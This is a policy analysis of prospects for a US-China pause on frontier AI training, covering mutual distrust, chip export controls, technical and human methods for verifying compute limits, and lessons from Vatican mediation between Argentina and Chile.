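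Liu's two subjects are connected, because governments can't agree to stop at a danger sign they define differently. A halt triggered by an agreed sign might also be easier for Beijing to accept than a general slowdown, since it would bind whichever company reached the danger first, and that would usually be an American one. Liu does not speak for the government, but he is a Chinese arms control expert whom officials could consult if they wanted to explore a conditional halt.

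### Doubts about intentions, and the copying dispute

An agreement is harder to reach partly because each government distrusts the other's intentions, doubts that the other would keep its promises under a new leader or in a crisis, and suspects it of using talks to gain or withhold technology.

Both governments already say they want safe AI. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI and found strong or moderate overlap in some areas, both on the risks and on how to govern them. But written policies can't reassure a government that fears what its rival would do with a decisive advantage.

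A dispute over copying adds to the distrust. On 23 April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing intellectual property from American AI labs "on an industrial scale" (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). Beijing called the claims "utterly groundless" (Xinhua, 2026, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*). In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT through distillation. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly (KPBS).

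Both sides have a point about distillation. It is a standard method that companies often use to make smaller versions of their own models, but Americans complain that Chinese developers use it on other companies' models without permission. Even if that is true, companies have an obvious commercial motive for copying an expensive product, so the copying is weak evidence that Beijing wants to dominate other countries with AI.

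Copying also weakens one argument against an American slowdown. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without American developers to follow closely. An American slowdown would therefore slow them somewhat too, as they ran out of stronger American models to copy. They could still catch up if the United States stopped for long, but it might take them longer than today's gap suggests.

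Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats to China's networks. The law professor Henry Gao told the New York Times, in an article that Infobae republished, that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and will never trade political security for an international agreement. In February 2025 Vance warned other countries that partnerships with "authoritarian regimes" would never benefit them in the long run, and China's Foreign Ministry objected to drawing ideological lines, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*.

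Talks could fairly quickly teach each government about the other's safety policies, but a government that fears its rival would use superior AI to weaken its political system also needs limits on that use. Neither government has offered such limits.

### Talks suspended over Taiwan

On 5 August 2022, two days after Pelosi left Taiwan, Beijing cancelled talks between senior military commanders, annual talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and illegal migration. The two militaries resumed high-level contacts only after the Woodside summit, 15 months later.

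Beijing also suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation on 17 July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. American officials said China was following Russia in refusing to discuss nuclear risks while other disputes remained.

Stopping such talks makes sense as a way for Beijing to put pressure on Washington, which has generally wanted them more, without risking a military clash. The United States has used meetings in a similar way. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed American airspace.

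Beijing's 2024 suspension was also selective, and it did not rule out discussing the subject later. A month afterward, the Chinese account of Sullivan's visit still mentioned a second round of AI talks, and that November Xi accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. Writing in September about his experience of unofficial arms-control talks, Liu (2024) argued in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* that China and the United States should still be able to establish a framework, because Moscow and Washington had done so during the Cold War.

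A pause would be more vulnerable to diplomatic disputes than a series of meetings. Suppose the two governments had stopped large training runs and met every month to exchange evidence of compliance. If Beijing suspended the meetings over an arms sale, American officials would lose that evidence just when they most expected Beijing to cheat. Negotiators could try to prevent this by agreeing that the limits and checks continue even when other talks stop. China has not yet agreed to separate nuclear arms control from other disputes in this way.

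American promises face a different danger, since a new president can drop them. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing rule for advanced chips. Trump's officials announced they would not enforce it and planned to withdraw it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether an American pause would survive a change of president. Xi has no term limit, so a crisis over Taiwan threatens his promises more than a successor does.

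Even the promises the two countries have kept were short. In Busan in October 2025, China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, and the United States suspended export restrictions on the affiliates of blacklisted companies, each for one year, according to AFP's *Fentanyl, beans and Ukraine* (2025). In September 2026 the leaders extended the trade truce by two months, which is shorter than some of the waits Amodei wants between models. A short promise lets each side leave soon if the other cheats, but companies could reschedule their training runs around a two-month pause.

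### Export controls and the November rule

American export controls make it harder to dispel the suspicion that AI safety talks are really about technology. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan described denying computing power to foreign adversaries as a matter of competition as well as security, so it is hard to persuade Beijing that the controls only protect against misuse. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Gulf News that China worries others may use "security" as a tool to restrict its development.

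On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. It had long restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy, but they could still rent the restricted ones in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed, if the centre later starts renting them to such a company. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

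The limit is roughly equal to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Together, these chips could perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At that speed, they would take about three months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Real training runs are much slower, so six months is more realistic. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies train models of today's size on rented chips, but would make much larger ones difficult to train.

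China could lose a large share of its advanced computing power under the rule. Before the rule, the think tank IFP expected nearly a third of that power to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). How much China loses will depend on how well Washington enforces the rule.

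Beijing called the rule "economic coercion" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, without specifying which agreement it meant, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials had complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Each side could therefore believe that the other had broken the bargain first, and a pause with unwritten terms would risk the same dispute.

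Some evidence suggests the rule was not a calculated move in the talks. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions to avoid damaging relations with Beijing.

The Commerce Department said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent, who leads the Treasury, is also the main American negotiator on AI, so Chinese officials were supposed to discuss shared dangers with the head of a department that had just helped cut off their companies' access to chips. Whatever the motive, this makes it harder for them to believe that safety and competition are separate subjects.

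Washington, by contrast, worries that China will use cooperation to obtain American know-how, and Trump's refusal to "open it up" reflects this. But companies accused of distillation needed access to American models, not to official talks, and discussing how to test for dangerous abilities would give them little help in building a better model. Joint safety research would be riskier, because the same methods can make a model more useful.

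The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Xi attended all three of their summits in 2026, though each followed a new American accusation or restriction: the April charge of theft, the September warning about distillation and the November chip rule. In October 2025, participants in an unofficial dialogue organised by the National Committee on US-China Relations agreed that limits on advanced chips would probably continue, with some exports of less advanced ones (NCUSCR, 2025). Beijing has so far been more willing to suspend talks over disputes about Taiwan than over chip limits, perhaps because it still hopes to bargain for the chips.

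### Whether the American chip lead helps or hinders a pause

One argument that the US lead in computing power makes a slowdown easier is that a country far ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind, because its rival will need longer to catch up. The lead also gives Washington something to trade. China wants chips more than almost anything else the United States controls, so American negotiators could offer to license some in return for limits on AI training. The Busan truce was a roughly similar bargain, except that China offered minerals rather than limits on training.

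Chip controls may hinder a pause because, if both countries stopped where they are, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Roussel and colleagues found that a large lead can keep the weaker country racing even if it makes the leader more willing to stop. When Amodei proposed slowing down and restricting chips together, China's Foreign Ministry and the Global Times responded mainly to the restrictions. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would eventually leave Washington with less to offer. Shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent after the November rule. Trump has said that if the United States doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", KJZZ reported.

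Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He said they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, Washington can keep its bargaining power through several rounds of talks.

Each side's objections would depend on what the pause froze. If the two countries banned training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, American companies would probably reach the limit first, while Chinese companies could keep growing until they reached it too. Beijing could hardly call this containment, but Americans who value the lead would object. If each country instead had to keep its training runs at their present size, Beijing could call it containment, and those Americans would have less reason to object. A common ceiling combined with licensed chip sales would offer China the most, but the chips would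 also make secret training easier.

Trump believes the United States is a year or more ahead of China, and he gives this as a reason not to slow down. This is the best evidence against the idea that a lead produces restraint, though his confidence may have made talks easier to approve, as Chan argued. A smaller lead would not necessarily produce restraint either, since a close race gives both sides more reason to cut corners.

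A chip lead is most useful for a short American slowdown, which does not need Beijing's consent. It could also help with a joint pause if Washington were willing to trade part of it away. While the United States keeps tightening chip export controls and offers nothing in return, Chinese leaders have good reason to expect that a pause would leave China permanently behind.

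## Checking that the other side has stopped

To check that each side is keeping to a pause, inspectors would have to find out whether each country has declared all its large computing sites, what the chips at those sites are doing, and whether forbidden work is going on somewhere else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a country trying to cheat would choose whichever check was easiest to beat, so the system would be only as reliable as its weakest check.

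No country has a complete system. The table shows how far each method had got by December 2026.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Who owns the chips | Partial records, but no international register |
| Visits to data centres | Whether declared chips are there | In use for US export controls |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Possible with existing technology, but not in use for export controls |
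| Power sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | Tested on single chips |
| Network recorders and re-running of work | Whether a developer described its work truthfully | Pilot on one rack of chips |
| Security features inside chips | What software a chip ran | On sale, but unproven against a hostile state |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Satellite images tested on known sites |
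| Whistle-blowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of cheating | In use in other fields |

### How many chips a large training run needs

The idea of policing AI training through its hardware goes back to Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Under that plan, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. Developers would keep enough records to prove to inspectors how they had produced those weights. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

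A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took, would need about 2,900 leading 2023 chips running for 100 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 40 percent of that speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would do 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing 10²⁵ by that number gives the chip count.

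Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 of these chips, Nvidia's H100s, draw about 130 megawatts (MW). The same arithmetic gives the following sizes for other limits:

| Size of training run | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW |
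| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 380 MW |

A cheat could also use fewer chips for longer. 1,000 H100s could finish the 10²⁵ run in about 290 days. The newer chips Washington used to set the limit in its November export rule are more than twice as fast, so about 1,300 of them could finish the run in 100 days.

### Tracking the chips

To check that a country has declared all its sites, an international body could record each advanced chip's serial number when it left the factory, and again at every sale until someone installed it in a declared data centre. If a chip never arrived, the body would ask its last known owner where it was.

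In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this would work for new chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But inspectors would also need access to China's own chipmakers, such as SMIC.

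Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them, and Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China. If China declared 99 percent of its 1.1 million, it would have about 11,000 undeclared chips. If those were as fast as H100s, they could complete almost four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

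Inspectors could check the register by visiting the declared sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such visits could work for export controls. The company sends an inventory and a map of its racks in advance. Inspectors then count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers against the records, and test that the equipment works.

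That last test matters because people have tried to fool inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing equipment with non-working replicas bearing serial-number stickers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send back particular chips at short notice, which would be hard if the chips were in another country.

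A location check is less intrusive. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away, which rules out Shanghai. The method doesn't work on chips that are switched off, and it doesn't show what a chip is doing.

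US lawmakers may soon require something similar. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give officials a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Regular on-site audits could meet that requirement, according to the bill text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called tracking "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said that staff from Nvidia, one of its members, had privately told him it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still has to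 pass.

This would be useful practice for a pause, but the bill is meant to keep American chips out of China and covers only exports. Under a joint pause, the United States would also have to register the chips in its own data centres and let China check them. Beijing already distrusts tracking by American companies. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips.

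### Finding out what declared chips are doing

The most reliable check is to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort when inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing, since it is easy to cut a building's power and confirm that it stays off. However, most plans for a pause would let people keep using existing models, which run on the same chips that train new ones. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer questions or do other work.

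One way to check for training is to measure the electricity a chip uses, because training repeats a cycle of calculations and weight updates that leaves a pattern in the current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp trained a program to recognise this pattern. According to Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the program was right 97 percent of the time on families of models it had not seen. It caught only 48 to 88 percent of the training that the researchers had disguised in one way, though a second test raised that to at least 98 percent.

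Kimpson tried the opposite approach, teaching a program what permitted work looks like and having it flag everything else. Kimpson used 23 hours of readings from a sensor on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. In a continuous test, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. But if the chip's operator secretly ran some training while inspectors recorded the examples of permitted work, the program could learn to treat training as permitted, with no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson also used a very small model on one chip, so the results may not carry over to a data centre with 100,000 chips.

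Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much work a chip has done. A chip can do the same number of operations with more or less energy, depending on settings its operator controls, so a cheating operator could do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from an older Nvidia chip, the A100, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They calculated that in the worst case a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format.

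Inspectors could reduce this to 5.9 percent by repeating the declared work themselves and restricting how the operator ran the chips. In a data centre with 100,000 chips as fast as H100s, 5.9 percent of the capacity over 100 days is still about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for five training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Inspectors would therefore need other checks besides power sensors.

Inspectors could check whether a developer had described a training run truthfully by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and code used between saves. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved weights, and see whether they arrived at the next set. If one interval in ten did not match the developer's description, inspectors who repeated 30 intervals would have a 96 percent chance of finding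 at least one mismatch. If only one in a hundred did not match, their chance would fall to 26 percent.

Inspectors could check inference in the same way, by regenerating some of a model's answers. Chips may round numbers slightly differently each time, so an honest developer's results may not match exactly. *DiFR* (2025) offers a statistical test to distinguish this harmless variation from the use of a different model.

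A developer could describe its declared work truthfully and still do something else on the same chips. One proposed safeguard is a sealed recorder on the data centre's network. The recorder keeps a hash of each piece of data that passes, which is a short code calculated from the data that would change if the data were altered. The developer keeps the data itself but can't later show inspectors a different version. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder for the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world. A secretly trained model would be of little use unless someone could get it out of the building, and sending it over the network would leave hashes of data that didn't come from any declared work.

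The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network recorders with the DiFR test on a rack of H200 chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, another company, Lucid Computing, has set up H100 servers with monitoring equipment that a government-funded team is trying to defeat. The team publishes its results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in promoting the field, but the field needs tests of this kind most.

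Chips could also provide evidence. Many already have secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run, and some can produce a digitally signed record of which program they ran. Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers could probably bypass the current versions of these features. Adding better ones would take years, and a government would have trouble confirming that a foreign chip contained nothing hidden. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

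### Looking for hidden sites

Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would not reveal a secret data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that inspectors enforcing a research ban can keep a new training method off the chips they monitor, but cannot stop someone from developing and using it on hidden ones.

Satellites can search for data centres without the other country's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws roughly 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips could be mistaken for a hospital's or a supermarket's. About 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a data-centre recognition program that found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one.

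The 2,900 chips needed for a 10²⁵ run would draw only about 4 MW, so satellites could easily miss them. A 10²⁷ run in the same time would draw 380 MW and be much harder to hide. Satellites could therefore help enforce a high limit on training compute, but not one as low as the limit in the MIRI treaty draft. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a government trying hard to conceal a site might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

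Electricity records could help inspectors find data centres, which use a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need power companies' cooperation to see the records, and a government could keep its use out of them by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce as much power as 100,000 H100 chips would use.

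People who work at a hidden site might report it. Suppose each employee independently has a 1 percent chance of telling inspectors within a year. With 500 employees, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent, but with 20 it is 18 percent. The real chances are probably lower, because a government would choose loyal staff for such a project. Baker and colleagues think that whistle-blower programmes and interviews could start sooner than the technical checks, but that nobody knows how well they would work.

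The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of any resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A whistle-blower under a joint pause would take a much larger risk, since reporting a secret government project to foreigners is normally a crime. Both countries would have to change their laws to protect whistle-blowers. China would also have to narrow the counter-espionage law it widened in 2023.

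### Why a fixed limit weakens

The MIRI draft estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³, after three years. About 107 H100s, roughly the number that fits in a shipping container, could do that in 100 days.

If the compute needed fell sixteenfold a year instead, training the same model after three years would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP (10²⁵ ÷ 16³). A single H100 could do that in ten weeks, and no inspector could realistically find it.

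We can't rule out such a fast rate. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later with less than an eightieth of the compute, on Epoch AI's rough estimates. But this is only one pair of models, and it is weak evidence of how quickly a country could advance alone, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could learn from other companies' discoveries.

Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work a chip can do with the same power grows 1.6-fold each year, or about fourfold in three years. Together with the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, three years of this would cut the power for the original 10²⁵ run from about 4 megawatts to 34 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 30 American homes.

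Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would then have to look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other checks, because inspectors can still monitor known chips and track new ones when the limit is low. Baker and colleagues think limiting compute can't keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think verification is more useful for delaying the newest abilities while people prepare defences against them. This is another reason to prefer a pause of a year or two to one lasting decades.

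### Inspection and secrecy

To prove that it is keeping a promise, a country may have to reveal secrets to its rival. An inspector who copied a model's weights could take the model back to their own country. Training methods are almost as valuable, and some data centres may do work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says a scheme acceptable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets helps explain why arms control is rare.

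The main proposed answer is to let a computer do the checking and tell the inspectors only the result. In the version that Harack and colleagues describe:

1. A network recorder or a security feature in the chips produces a code for each piece of work, without revealing its content.
2. The two countries build and guard a neutral data centre together, after inspecting all of its hardware.
3. The country under inspection sends its data and program there in encrypted form, and the computer confirms that they match the codes.
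4. The other country supplies tests to find out whether the work followed the rules.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the work passed.

The country under inspection would want to read the tests first, in case they contained a way of stealing information, but it could then prepare its models to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing so little information out that no one could use a test to steal much. The countries also need computers that neither suspects the other of tampering with. Harack and colleagues suggest that they jointly make some of the equipment from older, simpler kinds of chips.

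Nobody has built a neutral data centre of this kind. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing government or company secrets. This seems possible, but leading AI companies do not yet give full access to their systems even to the outside evaluators they have chosen.

Checking compliance with simple rules would reveal less about a developer's work than checking compliance with complicated ones. An inspector can confirm that a data center is switched off without seeing any code, but might need to examine a developer's data, methods and weights to check that it trained only a harmless model.

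Negotiators may also worry that a list of data centres would help the other side choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The locations of many large AI data centres are already public, so a register would reveal less than those disclosures did. Governments could also keep AI computers away from military sites, so that inspectors would have no reason to visit those sites.

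### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors mostly count physical things. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares each country's records of nuclear material with what inspectors find at its sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the agency also uses cameras, satellite images and samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. American and Soviet negotiators counted missiles, bombers and submarines.

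In AI, chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because they are physical, scarce and difficult to make. The comparison fails for the models themselves, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the store. Chips can also switch within a day from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

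Software has the advantage that a hash can show a file has not changed, whereas nuclear inspectors have no equally simple test for a warhead. Harack and colleagues point out that the internet already depends on automatic checks of this kind worldwide.

Nuclear verification developed over decades, whereas governments have paid serious attention to the most capable AI systems only since 2023. Better ways of checking also made new agreements possible. For example, Harack and colleagues write that new verification methods helped bring about the 1987 treaty in which Washington and Moscow gave up their medium-range missiles.

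The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any action there. If inspectors found a violation, the two governments would probably have to deal with each other directly, as Washington and Moscow did. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, followed by a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers. These steps would give a government options between ignoring an unclear reading and abandoning the agreement.

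### How long a working system would take

The simplest checks could start soon. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that governments could introduce site visits, location checks and the other methods in their paper within about a year. Harack and colleagues think engineers might need as little as several months of concentrated work to design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips. New features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to design and produce new chips, then replace enough of the old ones.

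Harack and colleagues estimate that a full system for checking compliance with rules on work in data centres would take five years of serious effort to develop. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI weapons. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they warn that cheats will probably be able to get round the technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress and outsiders have tried hard to break the checks.

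If the two governments agreed to a pause now, they would have to rely on chip records, visits, satellites and informants, and switch off any large site whose work they could not check. These measures might be enough for a short pause with a high compute limit, but they would be far too weak for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 290 chips could exceed in 100 days.

A longer pause would give engineers time to improve the checks, but it would also make secret training faster. Gan models a country that starts six months behind a leader and secretly resumes development while the leader keeps its promise. If the country resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after two years, it would need less than six months, because it would have kept installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the country would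 have 16 times as much compute by then.

The leader would therefore have less and less time to discover the cheating and respond. With Gan's illustrative costs, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, still much shorter than the five-year pause in a plan from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. These estimates depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that a pause meant to last for years should also limit the installation of new chips, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing.

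## When outside mediators succeed, and the Vatican's record

The Holy See helped prevent a war between Argentina and Chile in 1978 and helped the United States and Cuba restore relations in 2014. It failed to resolve Venezuela's political crisis in 2016, and Russia did not take up the Vatican's 2025 offer to host peace talks with Ukraine. Wiaterek's *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* cites the two successes as precedents for talks on AI. In both cases, the two governments accepted the Church as a legitimate mediator and, by the time they settled, wanted a deal.

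### Four kinds of help

| Kind of help | What the outsider does | What the parties risk |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | Invites the parties and gives them a place to meet | Time, and some embarrassment if nothing comes of it |
| Good offices | Carries messages and arranges contact | A leaked or garbled message |
| Mediation | Joins the bargaining and makes proposals, which the parties may refuse | Looking unreasonable if they refuse |
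| Arbitration | Decides the dispute, after the parties have promised to accept the decision | Losing outright |

Suppose two countries both claim a fishing ground. A convener would offer them a place to meet. Someone providing good offices might tell one government that the other would accept fewer boats. A mediator might propose 40 boats each, and an arbitrator would rule on who owned the water. The ruling would be legally binding, but the losing country could still defy it by sending its navy.

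### When a conflict is ready for talks

The political scientist William Zartman argues that timing matters as much as the terms on offer. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) argues that serious negotiation begins only when both sides believe they are stuck in a conflict that they cannot win by escalating and that hurts them both, though not necessarily equally. He calls this a mutually hurting stalemate. Both sides must also believe that a negotiated way out exists and that the other is willing to look for it.

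In El Salvador's civil war, for example, the rebels launched a major offensive in November 1989. It failed to start a popular uprising, and the army failed to crush the offensive. According to Zartman and de Soto's *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, each side concluded that it could not win. Fear of future pain can also lead parties to negotiate. Zartman writes that South Africa's government and its opponents began negotiating in 1990 because they feared a coming catastrophe, not because of the casualties so far.

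Zartman does not claim that ripeness guarantees an agreement, or that anyone can predict when a conflict will become ripe. The theory is hard to test because ripeness depends on what leaders believe, which outsiders often learn only afterwards. *The Hurting Way Out* (Görzig and Hofmann, 2016) adds that the two conditions can work against each other. If one side makes a generous offer, some factions on the other side may want to take it while the rest see no reason to stop fighting.

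Zartman and de Soto suggest that a mediator who arrives too early point out the harm the conflict is causing and propose ways to end it. If that fails, the mediator should at least make sure that both sides know whom to call later.

### Neutrality or leverage

Researchers disagree about what makes a good mediator. A powerful state can reward a concession or punish a refusal, but it has its own interests. Zartman and de Soto note that small states and private organisations arouse less suspicion, but can do little more than persuade or threaten to leave.

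The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that neutrality can make a mediator less believable. Suppose a mediator warns a government that its opponent will fight rather than give way. A mediator who cares only about peace would say this even if it were false, because the warning might produce a concession. The same warning is more convincing from a friend who wants the government to win. In a 2009 study of civil wars, Isak Svensson found that biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to produce agreements with detailed arrangements such as power-sharing.

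Kydd's argument applies to mediators who tell each side about the other's intentions. It matters less when the mediator mainly makes an attack more embarrassing, or keeps two delegations talking until one government changes its mind. The Holy See did both in South America.

### Argentina and Chile, 1978 to 1984

Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. An 1881 treaty had given Chile the islands south of the channel but did not define where the channel ended. The islands became more valuable as the law of the sea began to give coastal states economic rights up to 200 miles from shore. In 1971 the two governments agreed to British arbitration. A court of five international judges awarded the islands to Chile in 1977, and Argentina declared the award void in January 1978.

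Direct talks broke down that autumn, and both countries mobilised their forces. According to Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, Chile wanted a mediator with enough influence to keep Argentina from ignoring its proposals or attacking, while Argentina wanted one who would set aside the British award and start afresh. On 12 December 1978 their foreign ministers agreed within minutes on Pope John Paul II, but later that day the Argentine junta overruled its president, who had approved the choice.

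Argentina reportedly planned to invade the islands on 22 December and postponed the attack for a day because of bad weather. On the 23rd the pope told both governments that he was sending an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré. The pope had apparently meant to wait until after Christmas, but a warning from the American ambassador in Chile may have hurried him.

Samoré started with good offices, crossing the Andes four times with messages. He split his time about equally between the two capitals, even when he had little left to discuss. On 8 January 1979 the foreign ministers met in Montevideo and formally asked the pope to mediate. They also renounced the use of force, in a clause that Samoré first showed them when they arrived to sign. According to Time magazine, the two governments also promised to reduce the military build-up along their 2,600-mile border.

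The mediation began in Rome that May. Samoré mostly met the delegations separately and questioned each closely about where it might give way. He removed inflammatory language from proposals before passing them on, and assured both sides that no concession would bind them until they signed a treaty. He also kept explosive side issues, such as rival claims in Antarctica, out of the talks.

In December 1980 the pope proposed that Chile keep all the islands and that the two countries share the resources of a large surrounding "Sea of Peace". Chile accepted. Argentina never formally replied, and parts of the confidential text reached the Argentine press within a month. The talks then made little progress for three years. The Vatican spent much of that time settling new quarrels, including one in 1981 in which each country arrested the other's officials and Argentina closed the border.

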